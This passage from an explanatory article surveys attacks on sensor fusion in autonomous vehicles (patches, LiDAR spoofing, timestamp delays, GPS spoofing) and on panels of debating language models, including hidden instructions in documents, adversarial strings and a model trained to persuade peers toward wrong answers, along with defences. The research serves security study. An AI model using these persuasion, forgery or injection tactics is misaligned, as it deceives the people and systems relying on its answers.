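| at least two of three sensors report it | 2 | 2 |

Hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for nothing, which favours the first rule. But under that rule, an attacker who controls what one sensor detects can stop the car whenever they like.

### How one sensor can outweigh another

Early and midway fusion combine the sensors' data before detection, so there are no separate detections to put to a vote. Training determines how much the detector relies on each sensor, and ordinary training data does not train it to limit the damage that one sensor can do.

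A simplified detector shows how a deceived camera can override a working LiDAR. It reports an object when the score 0.2c + 0.8l is above 0.5, where c and l measure how strongly the camera and LiDAR features suggest that something is there. For an ordinary pedestrian, c and l are both 1, and so is the score. If the camera sees nothing, c is 0 and the score is still 0.8, which is enough to detect the pedestrian. But if a strange pattern can push c down to −2, a value that ordinary scenes never produce, the score drops to 0.4 and the detector misses the pedestrian. If the sensors voted instead, the deceived camera could at most fail to add its vote for the pedestrian.

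A single camera image doesn't fix an object's distance, which gives an attacker another opening. A camera places a point in its image according to X/Z, where X is how far the point is to the side and Z is how far ahead. A point 1 metre to the side and 10 metres ahead therefore appears in the same place as a point 2 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead. The image can show that there is a car in a certain direction, but false LiDAR points at any distance in that direction will seem to match it.

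### A patch that only the camera sees

In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked the camera because a printed pattern is cheaper than laser equipment. The camera might seem a poor target, since detectors that use LiDAR alone locate objects much better than detectors that use cameras alone. They tested six camera-LiDAR detectors, covering early and midway fusion, on recordings from real vehicles in the nuScenes dataset. They used the detectors' gradients to search for a pattern, which requires white-box access.

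They first found the parts of the image where changes did the most harm. A search could alter any part of the picture but was penalized for how much it altered, so it concentrated on the most sensitive areas. In four of the detectors, these were mostly the cars and people. In the other two, both called BEVFusion, the road and walls were also sensitive.

That difference determined which attacks worked. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy as mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. A patch on the road lowered it from 0.824 to 0.353 for one BEVFusion detector and from 0.886 to 0.553 for the other. The other four detectors' scores hardly changed. A designer who had tested only those four could have concluded that road patches were harmless.

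A patch on the target object worked against all six detectors. Their average confidence in the target fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while their accuracy on everything else in the scene stayed at about 0.95. An attacker could therefore hide one car while the system still detected the rest of the traffic, which would make the fault harder to notice.

The LiDAR data remained accurate throughout but gave little protection. The same kind of patch lowered a camera-only detector's confidence by 90%, from 0.955 to 0.095, compared with 79% for the detectors that also had LiDAR.

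### False laser points in line with a real car

An attacker can also deceive the LiDAR by firing laser pulses at it, timed so that the sensor records points where there is nothing. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tried this without considering what the camera would see. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four fusion detectors. The fourth did worse, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

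They then placed the false points in line with a real car, either in front of or behind it. The camera image shows a car in that direction, so the system matches the image to the false points. Hallyburton and colleagues call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region where an object boxed in a camera image could be. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is but nothing about the detector, and can't tamper with the camera.

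In one example, a real car 25 metres away produced 238 genuine LiDAR points. Twenty false points, scattered at random about 7 metres behind it, were enough to make the detector report the car at the false position and miss it at the true one. Unlike in earlier attacks, the attacker didn't need to trace the outline of a car.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven detectors, using recorded drives from the KITTI dataset. They varied the number of false points, from 2 to 200, and their distance. For nearly every target car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination created a phantom, whichever detector they tested. This measure favours the attacker, who in practice would have to choose a combination without seeing the detector's output. Hiding the real car was harder, but at 35 metres some combination hid about half of the targets from all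 but one detector.

Existing defences did badly, although their designers had built them to catch false laser points:

| Defence | What it checks | Frustum attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Whether laser points seem to pass through the object | 92–100% |
| SVF | Whether the object looks right from the front | 90% |
| ShadowCatcher | Whether the object casts a normal LiDAR shadow | 58–91% against fusion detectors |

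ShadowCatcher also dismissed between 64% and 97% of real objects when paired with fusion detectors, so no car could use it in that form. CARLO created a new weakness, because any rule that lets a single check reject a detection gives attackers an easy way to hide things. An attacker could put false points behind a real car, making it look as though laser pulses had passed through the car, and CARLO would then dismiss the car as a phantom. This worked at least 40% of the time at 50 metres.

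A phantom that lasts for one frame may not matter, because cars track objects over time and reject sudden jumps. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore moved the false points gradually. At a simulated junction, they injected ten clusters over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of them as a car accelerating towards the victim and predicted a crash in just over a second. In a motorway scene, five injections over one second made the car in front appear to pull away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up and close the real gap.

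### Fooling camera and LiDAR together

The previous attacks left one sensor with accurate data and relied on the system to misuse it. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a single object that neither sensor's detector would recognise. Paint changes the camera image but has little effect on LiDAR. Shape affects both, because a bump alters the light and shadow in the image as well as the distances the laser measures.

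The researchers started with computer models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, and moved points on the surface by up to 2 centimetres in each direction. At every step, they calculated how the object would look to both sensors and adjusted its shape to lower both detectors' confidence. This was a white-box attack on detectors from Apollo and another open-source driving system, Autoware.

Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, since no late-fusion rule can recover an object that neither detector reports. They tested four pairings of a camera detector with a LiDAR detector, each on 100 recorded road scenes. Both detectors missed the cone and bench every time, and the toy car 91% to 97% of the time. In a survey of 105 people, the altered cone looked as harmless as a normal one.

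The result depended on the search. Random dents of about the same average size fooled both detectors only 8% of the time. With the search, even changes limited to half a centimetre worked in 76% of scenes. Objects designed for one pairing of detectors also fooled other pairings about 75% of the time, so the attacker may not need the exact model in the target car.

These experiments covered fusion by hand-written rules, and Cao and colleagues left learned fusion for later work. Adding radar might help, though radar also responds to shape.

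Creating a phantom for both sensors takes more equipment than hiding an object. Khan and Hasan propose using an infrared projector to show the camera a false pedestrian and a second device to inject matching LiDAR points. The attacker would have to estimate how the two sensors are aligned, then place both illusions at the same spot within the same cycle, roughly a tenth of a second. Khan and Hasan report that a detector registered 342 of 400 such phantoms in KITTI scenes as real objects (85.5%), with rates of 88% for false cars and 83% for false pedestrians.

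That figure is weak evidence about fusion. Khan and Hasan pasted pictures and LiDAR points of real cars and pedestrians into the recordings instead of building a projector or injector, so the rate may mainly show how often the detector recognises realistic data. They also describe the target as an early-fusion system built on the PointPillars detector, which Hallyburton and colleagues classify as LiDAR-only. Injecting the laser points without the picture would have shown whether the camera half of the attack contributed anything, but Khan and Hasan report no such test. In their survey of attacks on vehicles, Khan and colleagues also note that car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so a projector would need far more power for an invisible beam to register.

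### Real measurements from the wrong moment

Cameras typically take 30 to 60 pictures a second and LiDAR completes 10 to 20 scans, so the system has to decide which picture goes with which scan. It usually compares the times written on them. For a picture stamped t_C, it chooses the scan whose stamp t_L is closest, and accepts the pair if

|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. The rule never looks at what the sensors recorded. If an attacker takes a scan made at 163 milliseconds and stamps it 183, the system will pair it with a picture from around 183 milliseconds and see no discrepancy.

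*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes DejaVu, an attack that misaligns sensor data in time. Delaying the LiDAR data by one frame reduced the accuracy of car detection by up to 88.5%. At ten scans a second, an oncoming car closing at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres between scans, so the delayed laser points no longer line up with the car in the camera image.

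Detection depended heavily on LiDAR, while tracking objects from frame to frame depended more on the camera. Delaying the camera by three frames lowered a standard measure of tracking accuracy by 73%. An attacker can therefore choose which sensor to delay based on the task they want to disrupt.

The attacker needs access to the car's internal network, so this is closer to an insider attack than to altering a sign. Shahriar and colleagues describe three ways to carry it out. An attacker could disrupt the protocol that synchronizes the car's clocks, which has no built-in cryptographic check. They could also take over a sensor's computer and falsify its timestamps, or impersonate the sensor on the software network that carries its messages.

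Checks for false objects are poorly suited to detecting this attack, because every object in a delayed scan was really there a moment earlier. The scan therefore has normal shadows and plausible shapes and motion. Shahriar and colleagues point out that several published defences check these features but not whether the data are fresh. Comparing two sensors' timestamps doesn't establish freshness either, since a match shows only that the recorded times agree.

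### Pulling the car's position off course

A car must also know where it is, often to within centimetres. It combines satellite positioning (GPS) with motion sensors and may match LiDAR scans to a detailed map. A common method, the Kalman filter, gives more weight to whatever is more certain at the time. If P is the variance of the position the car predicts from its other sensors, and R is the variance it expects of GPS, the new estimate is

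predicted position + K × (GPS position − predicted position), where K = P / (P + R).

An attacker who broadcasts false GPS signals has little influence while P, the filter's uncertainty about its own estimate, is small. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the other sources become briefly uncertain, as LiDAR matching might on a road with few landmarks. The filter then gives more weight to GPS, and the false signal can pull the estimate away from the true position.

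The table uses an invented example with an expected GPS error of 0.2 metres. The filter rejects any reading more than 2.58 standard deviations from its prediction, a limit that keeps 99% of genuine readings.

| | Other sources confident | Other sources uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the prediction | 0.1 m | 0.6 m |
| Weight given to GPS (K) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Largest false GPS offset accepted | 0.58 m | 1.63 m |
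| Resulting shift in the estimate | 0.12 m | 1.47 m |

When the filter is more uncertain, it accepts a more inaccurate reading and also gives that reading more weight, so the attacker can cause a shift more than twelve times as large. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has only 0.9 metres to spare on each side, and it would steer out of the lane to correct an error it had not made.

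The filter may then keep the false position and reject correct readings. After it accepts the GPS reading, its estimate of its own typical error falls back to about 0.19 metres. If LiDAR matching recovers at once and gives the true position to within 0.1 metres, the filter will accept only a reading within about 0.55 metres of its own estimate. The true position is now 1.47 metres from that estimate, so the filter rejects the correct LiDAR reading as faulty.

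Some defences avoid this problem by checking where a signal came from instead of whether it agrees with the others. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) describes cryptographic authentication for Europe's Galileo satellites, and time-linked tags that stop an attacker from replaying old signals. Other defences use physical clues. A receiver with two antennas can detect when signals that should come from different parts of the sky all come from one direction, and a car can compare its camera's view with satellite maps of its estimated location.

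### Cars that check one another

Cars can share sensor information by radio, so that one car can detect a pedestrian hidden from its own sensors by a lorry. As with several sensors on a single car, designers can choose to combine raw data, learned features or finished lists of objects. Only the lists give the receiving car separate conclusions to compare.

A car could accept a report only if most of the cars that can see the reported spot agree. Outvoting one car that sends false reports would take three such cars in total, by the same 2f + 1 rule that applies to classifiers. But in a queue of ten cars, only one may be able to see round the corner, so the other nine can't check its report. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, add that a vehicle can't compare measurements with others when none is within radio range.

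The receiving car can also check shared data against its own sensors. It could merge its data with data from a few randomly chosen neighbours, and reject the group if the result contradicts what it sees. With five neighbours, one of them dishonest, a random pair leaves out the liar 60% of the time, so the car would soon find a pair it could use. This catches a neighbour who lies about the road in plain view, but not one who places a phantom behind the lorry, where the car can't see and where shared data would have been most useful.

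Honest cars can also be wrong together. If they run the same detectors, they could all miss an object like Cao and colleagues' cone, and their agreement that the road is clear wouldn't show that it is. A car with a false GPS position may also report real objects in the wrong places, and it counts towards the fault limit even though it is honest. Li and colleagues describe a system, Crowd-GPS-Sec, that can expose such a car by comparing positions across many devices, but it needs enough devices outside the attacker's reach.

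### What defenders can do

Fusion already stops most careless attacks. The false laser points placed without regard to the camera rarely worked. To do better, an attacker has to know where real objects are, obtain the detectors or get into the car's network, and that added difficulty matters even when no defence is perfect.

Consistency checks can make the attack harder still if they compare something the attacker has not already matched. The frustum attack passes checks on direction because the attacker chose the direction to fit. A check on distance would be more useful. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that a defence called LIFE would miss the attack even though it uses a pair of cameras, which can measure distance, because it makes its comparisons in the flat image. They base this on LIFE's design and its creators' account of its limits, and did not run it.

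Training on attacks helps somewhat. Cao and colleagues retrained a camera detector on pictures of their altered objects, which lowered the attack's success rate against one pairing from 100% to 69%. In another test, smoothing the sensor data before detection lowered the success rate to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect. An attacker who planned for either defence might succeed more often.

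Training a fusion detector to resist attacks on one sensor can also make it easier to attack through another, according to 2022 work described by Li and colleagues. A designer who tests only attacks on the hardened sensor would miss this added vulnerability. The 2022 work proposed including attacks on every sensor in the training.

Certified defences would give the strongest assurance, because they prove that no change within a set limit can alter the answer. Li and colleagues describe one, MMCert, for models with several kinds of input. Cao and colleagues found that the certificates available in 2021 covered small changes to flat images. Extending them to the shape of a solid object was still an open problem.

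Tsai and colleagues would spread the defence across the vehicle. Their design keeps a trusted backup for each critical module, uses different kinds of sensors and algorithms, and changes the software configuration from time to time so that an attacker can't rely on it. They warn that adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't help against someone who knows how to attack them. A monitor compares the vehicle's behaviour with a model of normal driving and switches to the backup when the difference passes a threshold. Another check, which looks for unauthorised changes to the software, would catch a tampered detector but not a doctored cone, because the cone doesn't change the software.

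### What has happened on real hardware

The most striking results come from simulators. In one, a car controlled by Apollo drove into Cao and colleagues' altered cone in all 100 runs, but stopped every time in 100 runs with a normal cone. Hallyburton and colleagues made Apollo brake hard for a nonexistent object by adding false points to recorded sensor data and replaying the resulting commands. Shahriar and colleagues caused collisions and needless braking in a simulation with Autoware.

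Physical tests have covered parts of these attacks. Cao and colleagues put a LiDAR on a real vehicle and drove it around a 75-centimetre cube. The detector found an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 scans and a specially shaped one in 1 of 108. After losing access to the vehicle, they tested the LiDAR and a phone camera together on a miniature road, using a cone at less than a sixth of full size. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while at least one found the normal cone at 19.

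In a physical experiment, Hallyburton and colleagues aimed a laser device at a LiDAR with a parked car between them and moved the false points nearer and farther at will. In a second version, the car moved, but the LiDAR and the laser stayed still in both. An attack on the road would have to keep the beam on a moving sensor, which they did not demonstrate.

In their physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed pedestrians on a closed road with a camera on a tripod, then inserted the photographs into 30 recorded frames whose LiDAR data showed people in similar places. A real patch cut the average confidence in the pedestrians from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the patch still works when photographed, but the test didn't use a car, and the LiDAR data came from another street. Shahriar and colleagues used real automotive network equipment on a test bench, and Tsai and colleagues tested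 their defences on a small research vehicle.

Of the 48 studies in Khan and colleagues' 2026 review, only 15 included real-world tests, and few of those tried different weather or light. Only seven attacked sensor fusion, and the review cites just four studies that coordinated an attack on several sensors. None looked at attacks that degrade a sensor slowly over months, although a car has to stay reliable for years.

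Sixteen of the studies in the review proposed defences that rely on several sensors, often after fooling a single sensor, and many gave no evidence that fusion would stop the attack they had demonstrated. Khan and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that redundancy is enough to make a system secure, and partly to the cost of testing coordinated attacks, which requires a closed track, safety drivers and an instrumented car. Most university laboratories have none of these.

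## Do language models that confer correct one member's error or spread it?

In multi-agent debate, the designer lets the language models on a panel read one another's answers before they vote. This is meant to correct mistakes, since a model that has made a calculation error may detect it when it reads another model's working. But the same messages can carry a wrong answer from a fooled model to models that the attacker never reached. By contrast, fooling a car's camera doesn't change what its LiDAR measures.

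### How a debate works

When language models confer, usually three or four of them answer a question independently, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, and then take a majority vote.

Suppose an attacker has deceived one of three models and the other two are right. If the panel votes immediately, the right answer wins by two to one. If the models confer first, the attacker needs only one convert. Let s be the probability that an honest model switches to the wrong answer. If the two honest models switch independently, the wrong answer wins with probability

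1 − (1 − s)².

Suppose one model in a panel of three is deceived, and each of the other two independently has a 20% chance of switching to its wrong answer when they confer. The majority is then wrong 36% of the time, compared with zero for an immediate vote. Larger panels are safer. With one deceived model among five, the attack succeeds only if at least two of the other four switch, which happens 18% of the time. With one among nine, at least four of the other eight must switch, which happens about 6% of the time. These figures are probably too low, because every model that switches gives the rest another wrong answer to read.

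The attacker still needs a majority in the final vote, but no longer has to deceive a majority directly. Any fault limit has to cover every model that is wrong at the end of the discussion, and the number of wrong models may be within the limit at the start but exceed it by the last round.

The calculation leaves out that honest models may correct their own accidental errors when they confer. Whether conferring corrects more errors than it spreads depends on how easily models change their answers, and whether they change them from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

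### Votes before and after discussion

In an early test, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put one hostile model on a panel of three and instructed it to argue for a given wrong answer and never give it up. The paper compares a majority vote taken before the discussion with one taken after three rounds of answers. The hostile model's wrong answer counted in both votes, so any change came from the discussion. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on four sets of 100 questions.

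| Model | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |

This is close to a direct comparison between independent voting and debate under attack. Independent voting was clearly better for four of the five models. The exception was GPT-4o, which gained on two sets of questions and lost a little on the other two. On all four sets, its panels agreed with the hostile model less after the discussion than before.

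GPT-4o's resistance depended partly on how well the hostile model argued. Amayuelas and colleagues also had the hostile model draft several arguments each time and send the one another model ranked most convincing. GPT-4o then lost 5 points on the questions about common misconceptions, instead of gaining 2.6. Adding models or rounds did little to stop the attacks.

### Making a deceived model hold its position

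An attacker outside the panel has a harder job, because the deceived model has no instructions to lie. The attacker has to craft an input that makes the model give a wrong answer and stick to it when other models object. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker can do this while knowing only one member of the panel.

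In the M-Spoiler experiments, panels of language models had to label requests as harmful or safe. All the requests were harmful, and the attacker added a string of text to each one to get the panel to call it safe. An ordinary attack looks for a string that makes one model the attacker knows answer "safe", but that model often changes its answer as soon as another disagrees. M-Spoiler instead simulates a debate between the known model and a stubborn copy told to keep insisting that the request is harmful. A third copy picks the most stubborn of several objections. The search favours strings that keep the known model answering "safe" throughout the debate. It gives the most weight to the first answer, because a model that starts with "harmful" is unlikely to change to "safe" later.

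Liu and colleagues built the strings using Qwen2, then paired Qwen2 with various partners. An attack succeeded only if both models ended up agreeing that the request was safe.

| Qwen2's partner | Ordinary attack: success (%) | M-Spoiler: success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen2 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3 | 72.9 | 96.5 |
| Llama 2 | 25.7 | 57.6 |
| Mistral | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| Guanaco | 6.9 | 15.3 |
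| Vicuna | 6.6 | 7.6 |

The rehearsal helped, but the choice of partner mattered more. When Liu and colleagues built attacks on each of the other models in turn, 6% to 14% of the attacks fooled pairs that included Vicuna as the partner, while 44% to 97% fooled pairs that included Llama 3. Vicuna was hard to fool through a partner, but attacks built on Vicuna itself fooled a pair of Vicunas 80% of the time.

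Blocking the right answer was easier than forcing the wrong one, as expected when two models must agree, because one vote can block an answer but both are needed to reach one. With Llama 2 as the partner, the panel wrongly agreed on "safe" 57.6% of the time and failed to agree on "harmful", the right answer, 95.1% of the time.

### From two models to 101

Liu and colleagues then added copies of Llama 3 to the panel, keeping a single Qwen2. With three or more members, the attack had to fool only a majority.

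| Members | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 51 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Spoiler's success (%) | 96.5 | 64.6 | 54.9 | 35.4 | 22.2 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 9.4 |

Persuasion by Qwen2 probably doesn't explain why the attack worked at all against 100 copies of Llama 3. In the larger panels, each model read one randomly chosen reply per round, so each reply reached one other model on average. Even if every model that read a wrong answer adopted it, the number of wrong answers would only about double each round, so a single wrong answer would take six rounds to become the majority among 101 models. Unless the discussions were that long, the added text must have fooled many copies of Llama 3 directly. Some of the successes against pairs may also have been ordinary transfer, because both models read the altered request.

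Adding members to the panel helped less when the model the attacker knew kept the same share of it. In a test with attacks built on Llama 2, that model made up a third of the panel, and Llama 3 and Vicuna made up the rest. The attack succeeded 57.5% of the time against three members and 72.5% against fifteen. A designer therefore shouldn't expect more protection from running five copies of each model instead of one.

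Variety seemed to help. Attacks succeeded 13.7% of the time against a panel of six different models, compared with 35.4% against a panel of one Qwen2 and five copies of Llama 3. But the mixed panel included Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral, which had all resisted well in pairs. Like the test of committees that vote without conferring, this comparison can't separate the benefit of variety from that of including some more resistant models.

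Two simple defences had mixed results. Asking each model to check its own answer before the discussion lowered the attack's success rate with Llama 3 from 96.5% to 85.4%. A filter for improbable text caught most of the added strings, which look like gibberish, but was almost useless against a variant that uses fluent sentences. Ten volunteers who read the deceived models' arguments were harder to fool than the models on this task, and almost never agreed that a harmful request was safe. On a different task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, they accepted nearly 30% of the wrong answers.

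All of these models are now old, and most were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the main tests. Including a larger model was not enough to protect the panel, since 89.6% of the attacks still succeeded against a pair made up of Qwen2 and the much larger Llama 3 70B.

### One model posing as several

In a debate, a model can see how many others hold each view as well as their reasons. Language models tend to conform to a majority, and the attack in *MAD-SPEAR* (Cui and Du, 2025) exploits this. The attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that one member reads. That member then writes a message that looks like replies from several members, all confidently giving the same wrong answer.

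The main panel had four members, one of them compromised, and the forged message added two fictitious ones. The panel's accuracy fell from 100% to 26.7% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 86.7% to 46.7% on questions about logical fallacies. The attack still worked when only one member in six was compromised, and an extra round of discussion made the results worse.

These effects are large, but the tests were very small. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each test may have had as few as 15 questions. The compromised member was also the strongest, a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1. Without any attack, including it improved accuracy by around 56% over a panel made up only of the weaker model, moonshot-v1-32k. Part of the damage may therefore have come from losing the best member's help. A panel of identical Qwen models, which had no strongest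 member to lose, still fell from 94% to 78%.

Cui and Du also found that reasoning models tended to keep their first answers when others disagreed, while conventional models were more likely to follow the group.

The generals' formula, by which four members should be able to cope with one traitor, assumes that the generals know who sent each message. In this attack, the honest models had only the text to go by. Designers can remove this weakness fairly easily by having an ordinary program collect exactly one answer from each member and label it with that member's identity. A forged message would then still count as only one answer. The program would still pass on a persuasive argument that a traitor sent under its own name.

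### An insider trained to persuade

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a hostile model to persuade a panel through argument alone. The model, based on Qwen3-4B, debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds with three honest copies of the larger Qwen3.5-9B. It argued for a randomly chosen wrong option.

The panel's decision was the majority vote of the three honest models alone, so the insider could do harm only by changing their answers. The honest models' average accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%.

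To train the insider, Ju and colleagues first used records of earlier debates to build a simulator that predicts how an honest model will reply to a given message. Because the insider practised against this simulator, it needed only a few thousand debates with the real panel. During a real debate, it drafted eight arguments at a time and sent the one the simulator predicted would most increase support for the wrong option. The insider had access to the honest models' instructions but not their internal parameters.

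Training accounted for most of the effect. An untrained insider lowered accuracy only to 61.0%, or to 55.2% if it used the simulator to choose among its drafts. A trained insider that sent its first draft lowered accuracy to 31.9%. It had learned to present a derivation that seemed to lead to the wrong option, assert its answer confidently, and say the group had already agreed on it. The attack worked as well on questions from fields the insider had not trained on. On medical licensing questions, for example, it cut accuracy from 84.0% to 33.7%.

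The insider was also hard to spot. A language model that read the transcripts correctly named the insider in only 13.0% of debates, compared with 58.7% for the strongest earlier attack. So a designer can't assume that a model arguing for a wrong answer will look suspicious to another model.

One of the three honest models had instructions to be suggestible, which made the panel somewhat easier to attack. But that model's errors alone can't explain the result. If it had been wrong every time and the other two had kept their usual accuracy, average accuracy would have fallen only to about 46%.

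### Filtering messages or training the listeners

Ju and colleagues tried two kinds of defence. Filters hide some of the other members' messages from each honest model, and adversarial training uses examples of the attack to teach the honest models to resist it. The table gives the honest models' average accuracy.

| Defence | No attack (%) | Trained insider (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 25.4 |
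| Hide the dissenting answer with the least support | 68.4 | 46.1 |
| Hide a reply that scores below the reader's own | 68.3 | 36.8 |
| Hide replies less confident than the reader's own | 67.9 | 32.3 |
| Adversarial training | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The filters recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The best filter works while the insider is alone, but once another model adopts the wrong answer, that answer may no longer have the least support. The second filter is a version of Self-Anchored Consensus, which had done well against a weak attacker with a fixed script. Its poor result here suggests that a scoring model is a weak safeguard against messages written to persuade models.

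For the adversarial training, Ju and colleagues ran the insider against the panel and had the honest models write several replies to each situation. They marked a reply as consistent if it matched the answer the same model gave at that point in a debate without the insider, and as swayed if it didn't. They then trained the models to prefer the consistent replies. The training used no information about which answers were correct. It also protected the models against a different persuasive model, raising their accuracy against it from 42.8% to 68.1%.

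This is the strongest defence in any of these experiments, but Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider against the hardened models. Many defences against doctored images looked just as good until someone designed an attack for them. It is also unclear whether the hardened models would still change their answers when a better-informed model corrects them. Their accuracy without an attack shows that they still debate well with copies of themselves, but a copy rarely has much information that they lack.

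### Honest help from a different model

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured how a different model can help or harm the others in a panel. They replaced one model in panels of three identical models with a different model, which either answered honestly or argued for a wrong answer. The table shows the original models' average accuracy on mathematics problems before the discussion and after four rounds of revision.

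| Original models | Before discussion (%) | After: third member is a copy (%) | After: honest different model (%) | After: hostile different model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 44 | 41.8 | 71.1 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | about 76 | 74.8 | 81.4 | 74.5 |
| Llama 1B | about 42 | 40.1 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

Models that conferred with copies of themselves did slightly worse than models that didn't confer, so these panels risked spreading an error without any benefit. Conferring with a different model that answered honestly was much more useful, especially to Llama 3.1 70B, but one that tried to mislead it cut Llama's accuracy in half.

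The outsider for both larger models was gpt-oss-120b, a newer reasoning model from OpenAI. Some of the benefit that Nilayam and colleagues attribute to diversity may instead come from adding a model that is better at math. A test with an outsider of equal ability would help separate the two effects.

They also calculated how likely the outsider would have to be hostile before including it did more harm than good. For Llama 3.1 70B, their answer was 98.4%, which would make almost any outsider worth the risk. But the calculation understates the harm a hostile outsider does, because it uses the share of changed answers that ended up wrong, which was about 90% with a hostile outsider and 89% with only copies. The models changed their answers far more often with a hostile outsider, so changes to a wrong answer rose from 11.0% of all replies to 39.8%.

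Final accuracy gives a more useful threshold. If the outsider is hostile with probability q, including it raises expected accuracy when

q < gain / (gain + loss),

where the gain is the benefit of an honest outsider compared with a copy, and the loss is the harm done by a hostile one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gain is 29.3 points and the loss is 20.0, so the threshold is about 59%. By the same method it is about 96% for GPT-4.1 and 34% for Llama 1B, compared with the published figures of 87.6% and 76.5%.

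Even 34% is a high probability for a member chosen with care, so the case for an honest outsider still holds after the correction. However, the threshold weights all errors equally. A panel that approves payments might lose far more from one induced error than it gains from correcting several others.

### Helping a panel that already has a hostile member

An honest model from a different family might also protect a panel that already has a hostile member. Nilayam and colleagues took a panel of two honest copies of Llama 3.1 70B and one hostile copy, and replaced one of the honest copies with gpt-oss-120b. Among problems that both honest members got right at first, the share where at least one of them ended up wrong fell from 30.8% to 6.1%.

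Part of the fall comes from the counting method. The outsider counted as one of the two honest members, so the second panel had only one Llama that could switch to a wrong answer. If at least one of two identical models goes wrong 30.8% of the time, each must go wrong at least 15.4% of the time. Replacing one with a model that never changes its answer could therefore cut the figure to as low as 15.4% without helping the remaining Llama. The observed 6.1% is well below that, which is fair evidence that the outsider's arguments helped.

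The evidence from GPT-4.1 is weaker. On the same mathematics problems, the figure fell from 9.1% to 5.4%, but the change in who was counted could explain the whole drop. On a set of science problems, it fell from 7.3% to 2.6%, a little more than that change could explain. None of these comparisons is exact, because the outsider also changes which problems both honest members get right at first.

Nilayam and colleagues found no clear sign that better arguments did more damage. They had a hostile GPT-4.1 send four styles of message, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation. Honest members abandoned correct answers at rates between 5.4% and 10.0%, with no steady trend. This may not contradict the success of the trained insider, because GPT-4.1 was following instructions rather than using tactics learned through practice against listeners, and an honest model can check a mathematical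 derivation for itself.

### When conferring is safe enough

Discussion is best at keeping an error from spreading when honest members can check the answer independently. A strong model can redo a calculation rather than accept another member's wrong result, and GPT-4.1 lost almost no accuracy on the mathematics problems. Members have no such check when they judge whether a request is harmful or which of two conflicting sources to believe. A hostile member is likely to have more influence on these questions, which are also the ones where people most want a second opinion.

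When models are likely to answer correctly before they confer, independent voting is the safer default. A designer can also have the panel vote both before and after the discussion, which takes almost no extra computation. If the discussion overturns a clear majority, the system can treat the new answer as doubtful until something outside the panel has checked it. This would delay some valid corrections, but it would stop one persuasive member from reversing a decision unnoticed.

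The results on small models probably overstate the danger that simple attacks pose to the strongest current ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are well behind today's best models, resisted hostile colleagues far better than smaller or older models did. But newer models can still fail under some rules for sharing answers. In tests by Lee and colleagues, when attackers joined a panel that gave more influence to confident members, honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol usually ended up wrong on problems the model could solve alone. That failure may be due more to the rule than to how easily the model is persuaded.

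The results for the trained insider are harder to extrapolate. It was smaller than the models it misled, and nobody appears to have tested a similarly trained insider against a panel of current frontier models. Stronger panel models should be better at finding flaws in an argument, but an attacker can also use a stronger model to write it. A panel's resistance to a model that was only told to lie is therefore weak evidence that it would resist one trained against that panel.

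## What happens when the systems disagree?

A vote, a debate or a comparison of sensors can end without agreement. The system then uses its fallback, which an attacker may want more than a wrong answer. For example, someone who wants delivery robots off a pavement only has to keep each robot's camera and LiDAR from agreeing that the way is clear, which doesn't require any specific misreading.

### Wrong decisions and missing decisions

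Computer scientists distinguish two properties of systems that must reach agreement. Safety means never settling on a wrong decision, and liveness means eventually settling on one. Classifiers that agree to read a 20 sign as 70 have failed on safety, while classifiers that can't agree on any reading have failed on liveness. "Safety" is narrower here than in everyday use, because a car that stops for good on a level crossing is in danger even though its system has failed only on liveness.

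Requiring more votes for a decision improves safety but reduces liveness, because it makes every decision harder to reach, whether right or wrong.

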